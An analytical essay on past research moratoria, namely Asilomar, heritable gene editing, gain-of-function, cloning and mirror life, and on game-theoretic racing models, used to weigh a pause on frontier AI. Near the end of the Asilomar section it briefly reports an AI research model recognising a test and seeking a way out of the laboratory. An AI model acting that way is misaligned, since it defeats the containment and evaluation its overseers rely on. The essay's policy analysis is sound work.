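The letter asked researchers who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria only to weigh their plans carefully. It also asked the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

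Many scientists protested, and nobody could enforce the request. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says the moratorium was nevertheless "universally observed".

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, and 16 journalists watched. Some 60 of the scientists came from outside the United States, including five from the Soviet Union.

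The participants disagreed from the start. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions one panel proposed. Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought the panel on animal viruses was too lax and wrote a one-page minority report.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, proposed that researchers use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. This idea, called biological containment, appealed to people on both sides because it would make the work safer and let more of it resume. One group stayed up that night and had a rough design for a safer virus by morning.

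On the last day Berg's organising committee presented a statement it had spent the night writing. Brenner proposed a vote on whether work should proceed with safeguards because "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, who objected to voting without seeing the wording.

### Matching the containment to the danger

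*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions would be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
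| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Staff-only access, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Giving a virulent human pathogen resistance to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
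| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Nobody should do the experiment yet |

The participants therefore did not have to agree on a single date for resuming. A laboratory could start minimal-risk work at once, while much of the moderate-risk work had to wait for suitably weakened bacteria. Researchers who wanted to go faster had a reason to develop better containment.

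The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference. Its own guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, were stricter, according to the federal notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They graded laboratories from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, for work with the most dangerous known pathogens. They also graded the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that at EK2 only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

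A dense ten-litre culture holds about ten trillion bacteria, so even at a survival rate of one in 100 million, around 100,000 would survive if all of it escaped. This is why weakened bacteria could not replace physical barriers, and why the Asilomar statement was especially cautious about large-scale work.

The guidelines were not law, but NIH applied them immediately to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded, and could withhold money from anyone who broke them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines too (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies were exempt, though *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says that they have complied voluntarily.

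### Cambridge demands a say

Many people outside the field did not think scientists should settle the matter among themselves. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, and it later extended the halt.

The city then appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The city council made the recommendation law in February. Cambridge's halt had lasted about seven months, as long as the worldwide one. The board had reached nearly the same answer as the experts. Congress considered stricter controls but did not pass any.

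### Why the rules loosened

The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until December 1978. By then the evidence had changed in several ways.

Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s and that is unlikely to colonise the human gut. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a dangerous pathogen. Two British scientists had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too quickly for participants to absorb it.

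Biologists also discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions, now called introns. Animal cells edit these out before making a protein, but bacteria lack the machinery to do so. This suggested that bacteria carrying natural animal genes generally could not make the corresponding proteins (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Researchers also tested the danger directly by feeding mice bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice. The mice did not become infected.

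Some of the most cautious scientists changed their minds. Roy Curtiss had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions, but according to the National Library of Medicine, he later came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and urged the NIH to ease the rules for them.

The 1978 revision also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, reversing the burden of proof. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European and American scientists worked together to relax the US rules. These scientists had an obvious interest in the outcome, and some colleagues still thought the tests left important questions open. But later experience has supported relaxing the rules. By 1995, Berg and Singer could report millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Most no longer needed special regulation,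 and some schools had added them to the curriculum.

Waiting alone would not have produced all this evidence. The biologists at Asilomar could have learned about K-12 by consulting more specialists, but the discovery of introns came from genetic research. Fredrickson notes that some of the forbidden experiments were the ones that could show whether such experiments were dangerous. The graded rules let scientists learn from safer experiments before attempting riskier ones.

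### What the delay cost

By the shortest reasonable estimate, the halt lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975. It covered two types of experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (1976) treated the NIH guidelines as the end of the moratorium, which would make it 23 months long. Some work remained impractical until the NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, nearly four and a half years after the Berg letter.

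The rules affected the race to make human insulin. Copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and hardly any existed, so Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to use one in Britain. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the problem by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the restrictions on natural animal DNA did not cover. Genentech produced insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US regulators approved it in 1982.

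If the original halt delayed every later stage by its full length, it delayed the new insulin by about seven months. The true delay may be shorter, since the rules pushed Genentech towards a method that worked. Diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. Berg and Singer acknowledge that products arrived later than scientists had predicted, but blame unexpected technical difficulties.

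Other losses are harder to estimate. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) includes a complaint that industry could not try the technique on *Streptomyces*, the most important antibiotic-producing bacteria, because the work needed P4 facilities that did not exist. Research on cancer viruses was also delayed, and nobody knows what scientists would have discovered if they had done it a few years earlier.

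### Was the halt a mistake?

For the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, Imperiale and Casadevall called Asilomar "a remarkable success story" but judged that the fears behind it had been "greatly overstated". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as a model for governing AI and cites decades of research without a documented public health incident. That record is weak evidence that the rules prevented harm, because the experiments may have been safe anyway, and Berg and Singer believe they were.

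The halt may still have been a good decision. In 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured people, and delaying a small part of biology by seven months was a modest sacrifice for finding out more. The case for keeping strict rules until the end of 1978 is weaker, since much of the reassuring evidence was available in 1977. Distillations reports that in March 1977, when the political fight was at its worst, Berg himself said the halt had been right "in that time and place" but would not say whether he would do it again.

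### Who decided, and what they left out

Berg chose the people who came to Asilomar, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that the field could not regulate itself wisely without the public, but the conference never formally discussed it. The attendees wrote rules that proved stricter than necessary, although the usual fear about self-regulation is that insiders will be too lenient. They may have been strict partly because lawyers had warned them the evening before the final vote that courts and governments would step in.

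Their commercial interests are more troubling. Yi describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. Stanford argued that it could use licences to make companies follow safety rules. Yi finds little evidence that this worked, and argues that the moratorium failed to deal with growing commercial pressure.

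That pressure soon led to a breach of the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for another month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

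The organisers also left out wider questions, and in the opening session David Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of people and military uses. Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because time was short and those applications seemed remote. The narrower agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days. But scientists had to face the genetic engineering of people again decades later, and military use was much less remote than the organisers thought.

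The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union had joined it but was secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme. Soviet scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, the first type of experiment listed in the Berg letter. The halt did not cause this, and rules against laboratory accidents were never likely to stop a government that wanted weapons. Still, the halt can only be called "universally observed" for research that other scientists could see.

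### Could AI developers do the same?

In 1974 the organisers could bring most of the field's leaders together. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a short domestic pause could take advantage of most of the work happening in the United States. AI developers also need huge numbers of scarce chips, whereas biologists needed little more than an ordinary laboratory and an enzyme that they readily shared. But a US pause would leave out Chinese developers, and DeepSeek has shown how quickly they can catch up.

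AI has no equivalent of the NIH, which paid for most recombinant DNA research and could stop paying. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who usually want faster progress. Governments have other leverage. In June 2026, the US used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the models returned in stages that depended on evidence, and that existing rules for stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of reopening. Most of the discussion at Asilomar was about reopening research in this way.

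The Berg letter was also unusually specific. A biologist could tell from the plan for an experiment whether it was on the list. The 2023 letter on AI asked developers to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its purpose. A closer equivalent in 2026 would be to stop using new models for AI research while other work continued. Even then, developers would have to test a model before they knew which restrictions should apply.

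Biologists also knew that a meeting in early 1975 would decide what came next. The 2023 letter included no plans for such a meeting, and the AI employees who called for pacing in July 2026 set no date for a decision. A company asked to stop would reasonably want to know who could allow it to resume and what evidence they would require.

Commercial pressure would make a voluntary halt harder to sustain in AI than it was in recombinant DNA research. The 1974 halt began before anyone had a product to sell, and compliance slipped once laboratories were racing to make insulin. AI companies already have products, large revenues and impatient customers, so they are closer to the insulin laboratories of 1977. A voluntary halt in AI would probably need outside inspection from the start.

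Delay could also do far more harm if advanced AI could prevent as many deaths as Bostrom hopes. Few people think it could do so immediately, but nobody had comparable hopes for the experiments that stopped in 1974.

The biggest difference is what researchers can learn from tests. K-12 could not recognise a test or look for a way out of the laboratory, as OpenAI's research model did in September 2026. It also stayed much the same from year to year, so evidence from 1977 still applied in 1978. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may be dangerous in ways the old one was not. They could still copy the graded rules, but they would have to start each significantly more capable model under strict containment and relax it only when evidence about that model justified doing so.

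## Heritable gene editing and other research restraints

The rules on recombinant DNA loosened within five years because the work proved safer than people had feared. Biologists set a limit against heritable gene editing in 2015, and it remains in place, although one scientist has violated it and several companies would like to relax it.

Heritable editing, often called germline editing, means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. Scientists usually edit with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell changes the sequence there as it repairs the cut. Doctors already use CRISPR on somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, and US regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. The restraint is mainly on starting a pregnancy, and some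 countries let researchers edit embryos that never leave the laboratory.

### From a warning to three births

In March 2015 a group of scientists publicly discouraged attempts to make gene-edited children. The group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies helped to organise the first international summit on the subject. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the summit's committee decided that laboratory research should continue, but that nobody should use heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour.

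*Initial heritable genome editing* contrasts the near-moratorium of 2015 with two more permissive reports that followed. In 2017 the US National Academies set out criteria for first clinical trials, and in 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics also accepted some uses in principle.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from infecting his children by washing his sperm, so the twins took on the risks of editing for very little benefit.

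He Jiankui had kept the work from the public, but the Associated Press reported that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected in an email but did not disclose the pregnancy publicly. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarises a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, who said that He was out of jail and editing genes again, without government support.

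### Five years, then ten

In March 2019, Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. Countries would voluntarily pledge not to allow any for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, according to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*, each country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, evaluated the case openly and had broad agreement among its people.

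The US academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission instead. Its 2020 report advised against any pregnancy until researchers could edit embryos reliably, and warned that better tools might not solve one problem, which is that CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells to test, so it can miss errors in the rest. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that would check every cell, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that neither the evidence on safety nor the public debate had advanced enough for heritable editing to go ahead.

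In May 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the societies, who said scientists lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The societies are fairly open about their own interest in the matter. Their members develop somatic treatments, and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field.

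### Start-ups test the line

Three American start-ups were exploring embryo editing by the end of 2025: Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that she wanted "to be the company that does this in the light". The company shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Tie then launched Origin Genomics, which plans to correct severe inherited diseases and to operate only in the United States. In September, it was still testing its technology on cells and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

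Others have looked abroad. Undark reports that Preventive considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and that a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio talked about gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Max Berry, a biologist at another company, said at a 2025 gathering in Berkeley that, with enough money, somebody could implant edited embryos overseas within 12 to 24 months. The three societies estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade".

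The tools have improved since 2018. In one 2020 study of CRISPR, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. A newer method has cut unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits, though this was in somatic cells. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Editing that early could reduce the problem of mixed cells. But that month *Chemical & Engineering News* ran the headline "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others", which ISCT, one of the three societies, lists among its press coverage.

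Some supporters want heritable editing because of AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the Berkeley gathering, thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to pair a halt to AI with genetic engineering rests on a similar hope. Under that plan, the two restraints would conflict, because the halt to AI would have to last until the edited children grew up. Many geneticists doubt that editing could raise intelligence, since so many genes affect it.

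### What holds the line

National law does most of the work. Researchers at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, and Dalhousie University surveyed 106 countries in 2020. Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* gives these results:

| Policy on heritable editing | Countries |
|---|---|
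| Prohibited | 70 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Unclear, or no policy | 31 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |

The United States restricts heritable editing through a rider, a short clause that Congress attaches to the yearly budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than through an ordinary law. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and can normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The version of the rider published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves a heritable change to a human embryo and treats the application as "not received", so the 30 days never begin.

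Congress first passed the rider for fiscal 2016 and has to renew it every year. In 2019 a draft budget omitted it until a House committee restored it (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). The 2027 budget bill before Congress keeps the same wording. Meanwhile, a temporary budget extends the FDA's funding under the 2026 conditions (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*). It expires on 11 December 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. US law had therefore not changed by early December, but the rider depended on a temporary budget that was due to expire within days.

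The rider is crude because it prevents the FDA from looking at the evidence, so a company with excellent data is treated the same as one with none. It also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases. Britain legalised that treatment in 2015, and in 2025 doctors there reported eight births.

Funders, patent holders, employers and journals can withhold things a scientist needs. The NIH does not fund embryo editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses important CRISPR patents, bans heritable uses in its licences. After He's announcement, his university dismissed him and no journal published his paper on the twins. The three societies want to go further by denying money and academic rewards to anyone who edits embryos to start a pregnancy without approval, and by restricting access to the equipment and materials.

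### What the restraint prevented

He's three children are the only gene-edited babies publicly known. A secret birth is possible, and nobody would necessarily notice it.

Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* argued in 2019 that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who "acted secretively and in breach of a clear scientific consensus". Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, also doubt that a moratorium or new treaties would work, and would prefer that scientists and doctors in the field develop shared norms and adjust them as the evidence changes. He's case raises doubts about that approach too, because he broke such a norm and at least one colleague who knew kept quiet.

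Rules affect a company more than a secretive scientist, because a company needs investors, clinics and paying customers. The start-ups' interest in changing or getting round the US rider suggests that it does constrain them. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way round federal limits. But the talk of Honduras and the Emirates shows that a firm might escape the rider by going abroad.

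The restraint has also been easy to keep, because few families need heritable editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put these cases at fewer than a dozen US births a year. The 2020 commission thought there might be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease, but that would still be a small market.

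Demand for cleverer or taller children could be far larger. Berry told the Berkeley audience that heritable editing "is Only for Enhancement". If enhancement ever works, the restraint will be much harder to maintain than it has been so far.

### A date or a condition

The proposals differ in how the restraint would end. The 2015 summit set conditions, the 2025 societies chose a ten-year period, and Lander's group combined a set period with conditions for what followed.

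A moratorium with a fixed term is easy to check but may end at the wrong time. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that making embryo editing safe takes five years, a 50 percent chance that it takes ten, and a 25 percent chance that it takes twenty. A ten-year moratorium would then have a 50 percent chance of ending on time, a 25 percent chance of holding back a safe treatment for five years, and a 25 percent chance of expiring ten years too soon.

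Something like the last case nearly happened. If governments had adopted a five-year period in 2019, it would have ended in 2024, a year before the three societies judged that scientists needed at least ten more years. The new date may also move. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) argues against heritable editing "for at least the next 10 years", which, read literally, moves the earliest end from 2035 to 2036. It also adds a condition, that the moratorium last until there are strong ethical, legal and international rules.

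Conditions avoid this problem only if someone can tell when they are met. A condition about safety can be fairly precise, such as a limit on unwanted edits per embryo. "Broad societal consensus" is much vaguer, and supporters and opponents of heritable editing could both cite the same 2020 Pew survey as proof of it. Majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

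A moratorium probably works best if it sets a date on which a named body must judge the evidence against conditions it published at the start. The body could then extend the moratorium, end it, or allow only the safest uses. Congress must renew the US rider each year, but the rider sets no conditions and requires no body to examine the evidence.

Time alone does not produce the debate, either. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and bought time for discussion, but that the discussions had a long way to go and scientists were becoming less willing to have them. Over a decade of delay, editing tools have improved because companies and laboratories had reasons to develop them, but there has been much less progress toward agreement about whether to use them.

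### Viruses, clones and mirror bacteria

**Gain-of-function research** makes a virus deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this work for a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

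The pause stopped 21 projects, though officials later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review for each risky proposal. The pause may have lasted only three years because ending it required only a new policy, which the government could write itself.

In 2016 officials decided that a plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses, in a project involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, fell outside the US pause on funding for gain-of-function research. People still argue about that decision. The pause covered only US government money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

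**Human cloning.** Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories not to do it. A national commission then recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed a ban, but many other countries did, and the United Nations General Assembly called for one in a nonbinding declaration in 2005.

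In 2002 a company linked to a religious group that believes in aliens claimed to have cloned a baby, but offered no proof. Nobody has proved a claim of human cloning since then. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported cloning two monkeys after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. It would be deeply unethical to try a method that fails so often on women, and people who cannot conceive have other ways to become parents.

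**Mirror life.** Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science* and asked researchers not to build one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells.

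They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so scientists who stop now give up little. They can also still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. It is much too early to say whether the restraint will last once building the bacterium becomes easy.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Reward for breaking ranks | Who could do it | Would outsiders notice? | Substitute | Result |
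|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientific credit; products came later | Many laboratories | Only if the scientists published | Weakened bacteria, safer experiments | Open research stopped; the Soviet military programme did not |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Scientific credit | Few specialised laboratories | Yes for US grants, otherwise often not | Partial: other ways to study viruses | Most affected US projects stopped, with exemptions |
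| Human cloning, since 1997 | Fame; few customers | Skilled fertility laboratories | Only if somebody announced it | IVF, donors, adoption | No proven case |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Fame; possibly a large market for enhancement | Many laboratories with access to IVF | Only if somebody announced it | Embryo testing for most couples | Three known children |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientific credit | Few, for now | Perhaps not until it spread | Mirror molecules without the bacterium | Too early to judge |

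Across the five cases, the size of the reward and the availability of a substitute fit the results better than the number of actors does. Thousands of people could probably have attempted heritable editing, but few had much to gain. Still, five cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially since all five come from biology and one has barely begun.

The difficulty of detecting violations didn't ruin these restraints, perhaps because fame was a large part of the reward. He Jiankui broke the rule in secret but had to announce it to get any credit. Someone who wants a weapon or a commercial advantage has no such reason to disclose their work. The Soviet bioweapons programme, for example, stayed hidden for years.

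### Slowdowns that failed

These cases may make restraint look easier than it is. People remember Asilomar because scientists stopped, and they tend to forget calls to stop that everyone ignored. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts to hold back a technology had worked. A historian who found 15 of the successes but only 10 of the failures would conclude that 60 percent of attempts succeed.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has looked for "technological temptations" that people resisted despite strong incentives. In 2023 Rick Korzekwa summarised three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In each, people held back from something that might have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Korzekwa cautioned that it was unclear how much of that value any single actor could have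 captured.

The project shows that restraint is possible even when a lot of money is at stake, but not how often it works, because the project selects cases in which people held back. More usefully, Korzekwa found that social norms were strongest when enforceable rules supported them, and that scientists had the most influence before an industry had developed.

Failures are easy to find once one looks for them:

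- In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Several great powers stayed out of the renewed ban in 1907, and by the First World War both sides were bombing cities from the air.
- In October 1949 the US government's scientific advisers on atomic energy, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.
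- In 1972 the journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on IVF in humans. British researchers carried on, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

The first two restraints failed because rivals feared falling behind. The third failed because a small team disagreed with it, and millions of families are glad it did. A failed slowdown is therefore not always a loss, since a successful one may stop something good.

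The historical record can also leave out successful restraint, because historians can't count dangerous ideas that scientists quietly dropped. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common, so the record can't reliably show how often restraint would work for AI.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is to restrict a specific step, as the Berg letter did. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is also a specific step, and biologists can tell whether somebody has done it. The gain-of-function pause had a vague boundary, which caused a lot of trouble, and the phrase "significantly more capable model" would be at least as vague a boundary for AI.

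A second lesson is to control something that developers need. The rider relies on the need for FDA approval, the gain-of-function pause relied on the need for grants, and the Broad Institute relies on its patents. For frontier AI, that could be chips, which are much easier to control than the modest laboratory and fertility clinic that He Jiankui needed.

Insiders can also help expose violations. Mello knew about the pregnancy seven months before the public did. Many employees of an AI company would know if it broke an agreement, but they would need somewhere to report it and protection if they did.

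Restraining AI would require a larger sacrifice than banning heritable gene editing did. Seventy countries could ban heritable editing partly because almost none of their citizens or companies lost anything. If 70 countries with no frontier AI developers banned frontier AI progress, the ban would not slow that progress. The few countries that do have such developers expect to gain wealth and military power from them, which makes AI more like the hydrogen bomb than like cloning in this respect.

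Substitutes for frontier AI are also less satisfying than those for gene editing. During a slowdown, a hospital or law firm could still get a lot from existing models, much as most couples can use embryo testing instead of editing. But existing models would not satisfy a company or government that wants to be ahead of everyone else.

Korzekwa also found that blocking deployment can slow a technology's development, because costs fall as people build and use more of it. That makes sense for nuclear power stations but less sense for AI models, because companies also use them internally.

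Finally, breaching a restraint on AI research could make further research easier. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and any descendants they have, but it did not make the next experiment easier. A developer that secretly let its model do AI research might have a much stronger model within months, leaving other developers little time to discover the breach and respond.

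## How much delay rivals allow

A company or country that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. How long it can delay without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is, how much its rivals rely on copying it, and whether they would slow down too.

### A race neither side wants

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause AI research or keep advancing. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4. A country that advances alone gets all of that control, and if both make the same choice, each expects half. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

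If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

| Country's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries prefer 2.5 to 1.0, but each does better by advancing whatever the other does. So both advance and get 1.0. (Gan chose these values for illustration.)

Even unreliable inspections could deter a rational government from cheating. Suppose a country that discovers a rival's secret advance can restart its own research in time, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is then worse than pausing if the chance of discovery is above 32 percent. But a government that cheated anyway at that detection rate would succeed about two times in three.

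A penalty of more than 0.7 for advancing would also work, because pausing would then be better whatever the rival did. A government can impose such a penalty on companies through fines, but no one can easily impose one on the United States or China.

A country with a large enough lead would pause without any agreement, as long as it could restart before its rival caught up. If it would keep control of AI even while paused, its payoff from pausing would be 4.3 or 3.8, depending on what the rival did, compared with 3.2 or 2.2 from advancing.

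### What the racing models find

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. A team's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding safely. At e = 1, the team minds that as much as a disaster.

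Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the better one is ahead by Δ. It can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, because at any higher level the other team would gain by being less safe. If Δ is 0.3, the chance of avoiding disaster is 30 percent when e is 1 and 60 percent when e is 0.5. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger. Better information can also increase it, because a team that knows its rivals are close will take more risk.

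According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that splitting the industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, companies would slow to the pace of a common rule if each published its research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But foreign rivals could read the findings too.

Developers can also respond to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible.

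If the firms base their decisions only on current capabilities and safety, the result depends on the hazard rate. When the rate is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the rate is high, only pacing is stable.

The hazard may have to be alarmingly high before firms profit from restraint. Suppose it is constant once AI gets ahead of safety. Two evenly matched firms then earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g) × k, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed and k is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If g is 0.4 and k is 10 percent a year, the hazard must exceed 6 percent a year. Below that, the firms would rather race, because the model counts only their lost profits and not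 the losses to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The older, seemingly contradictory finding that information is dangerous comes from a model in which teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to respond to a rival that speeds up. Companies that have months to respond are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so their situation favours openness about capabilities. The older result might apply in the last weeks of a race.

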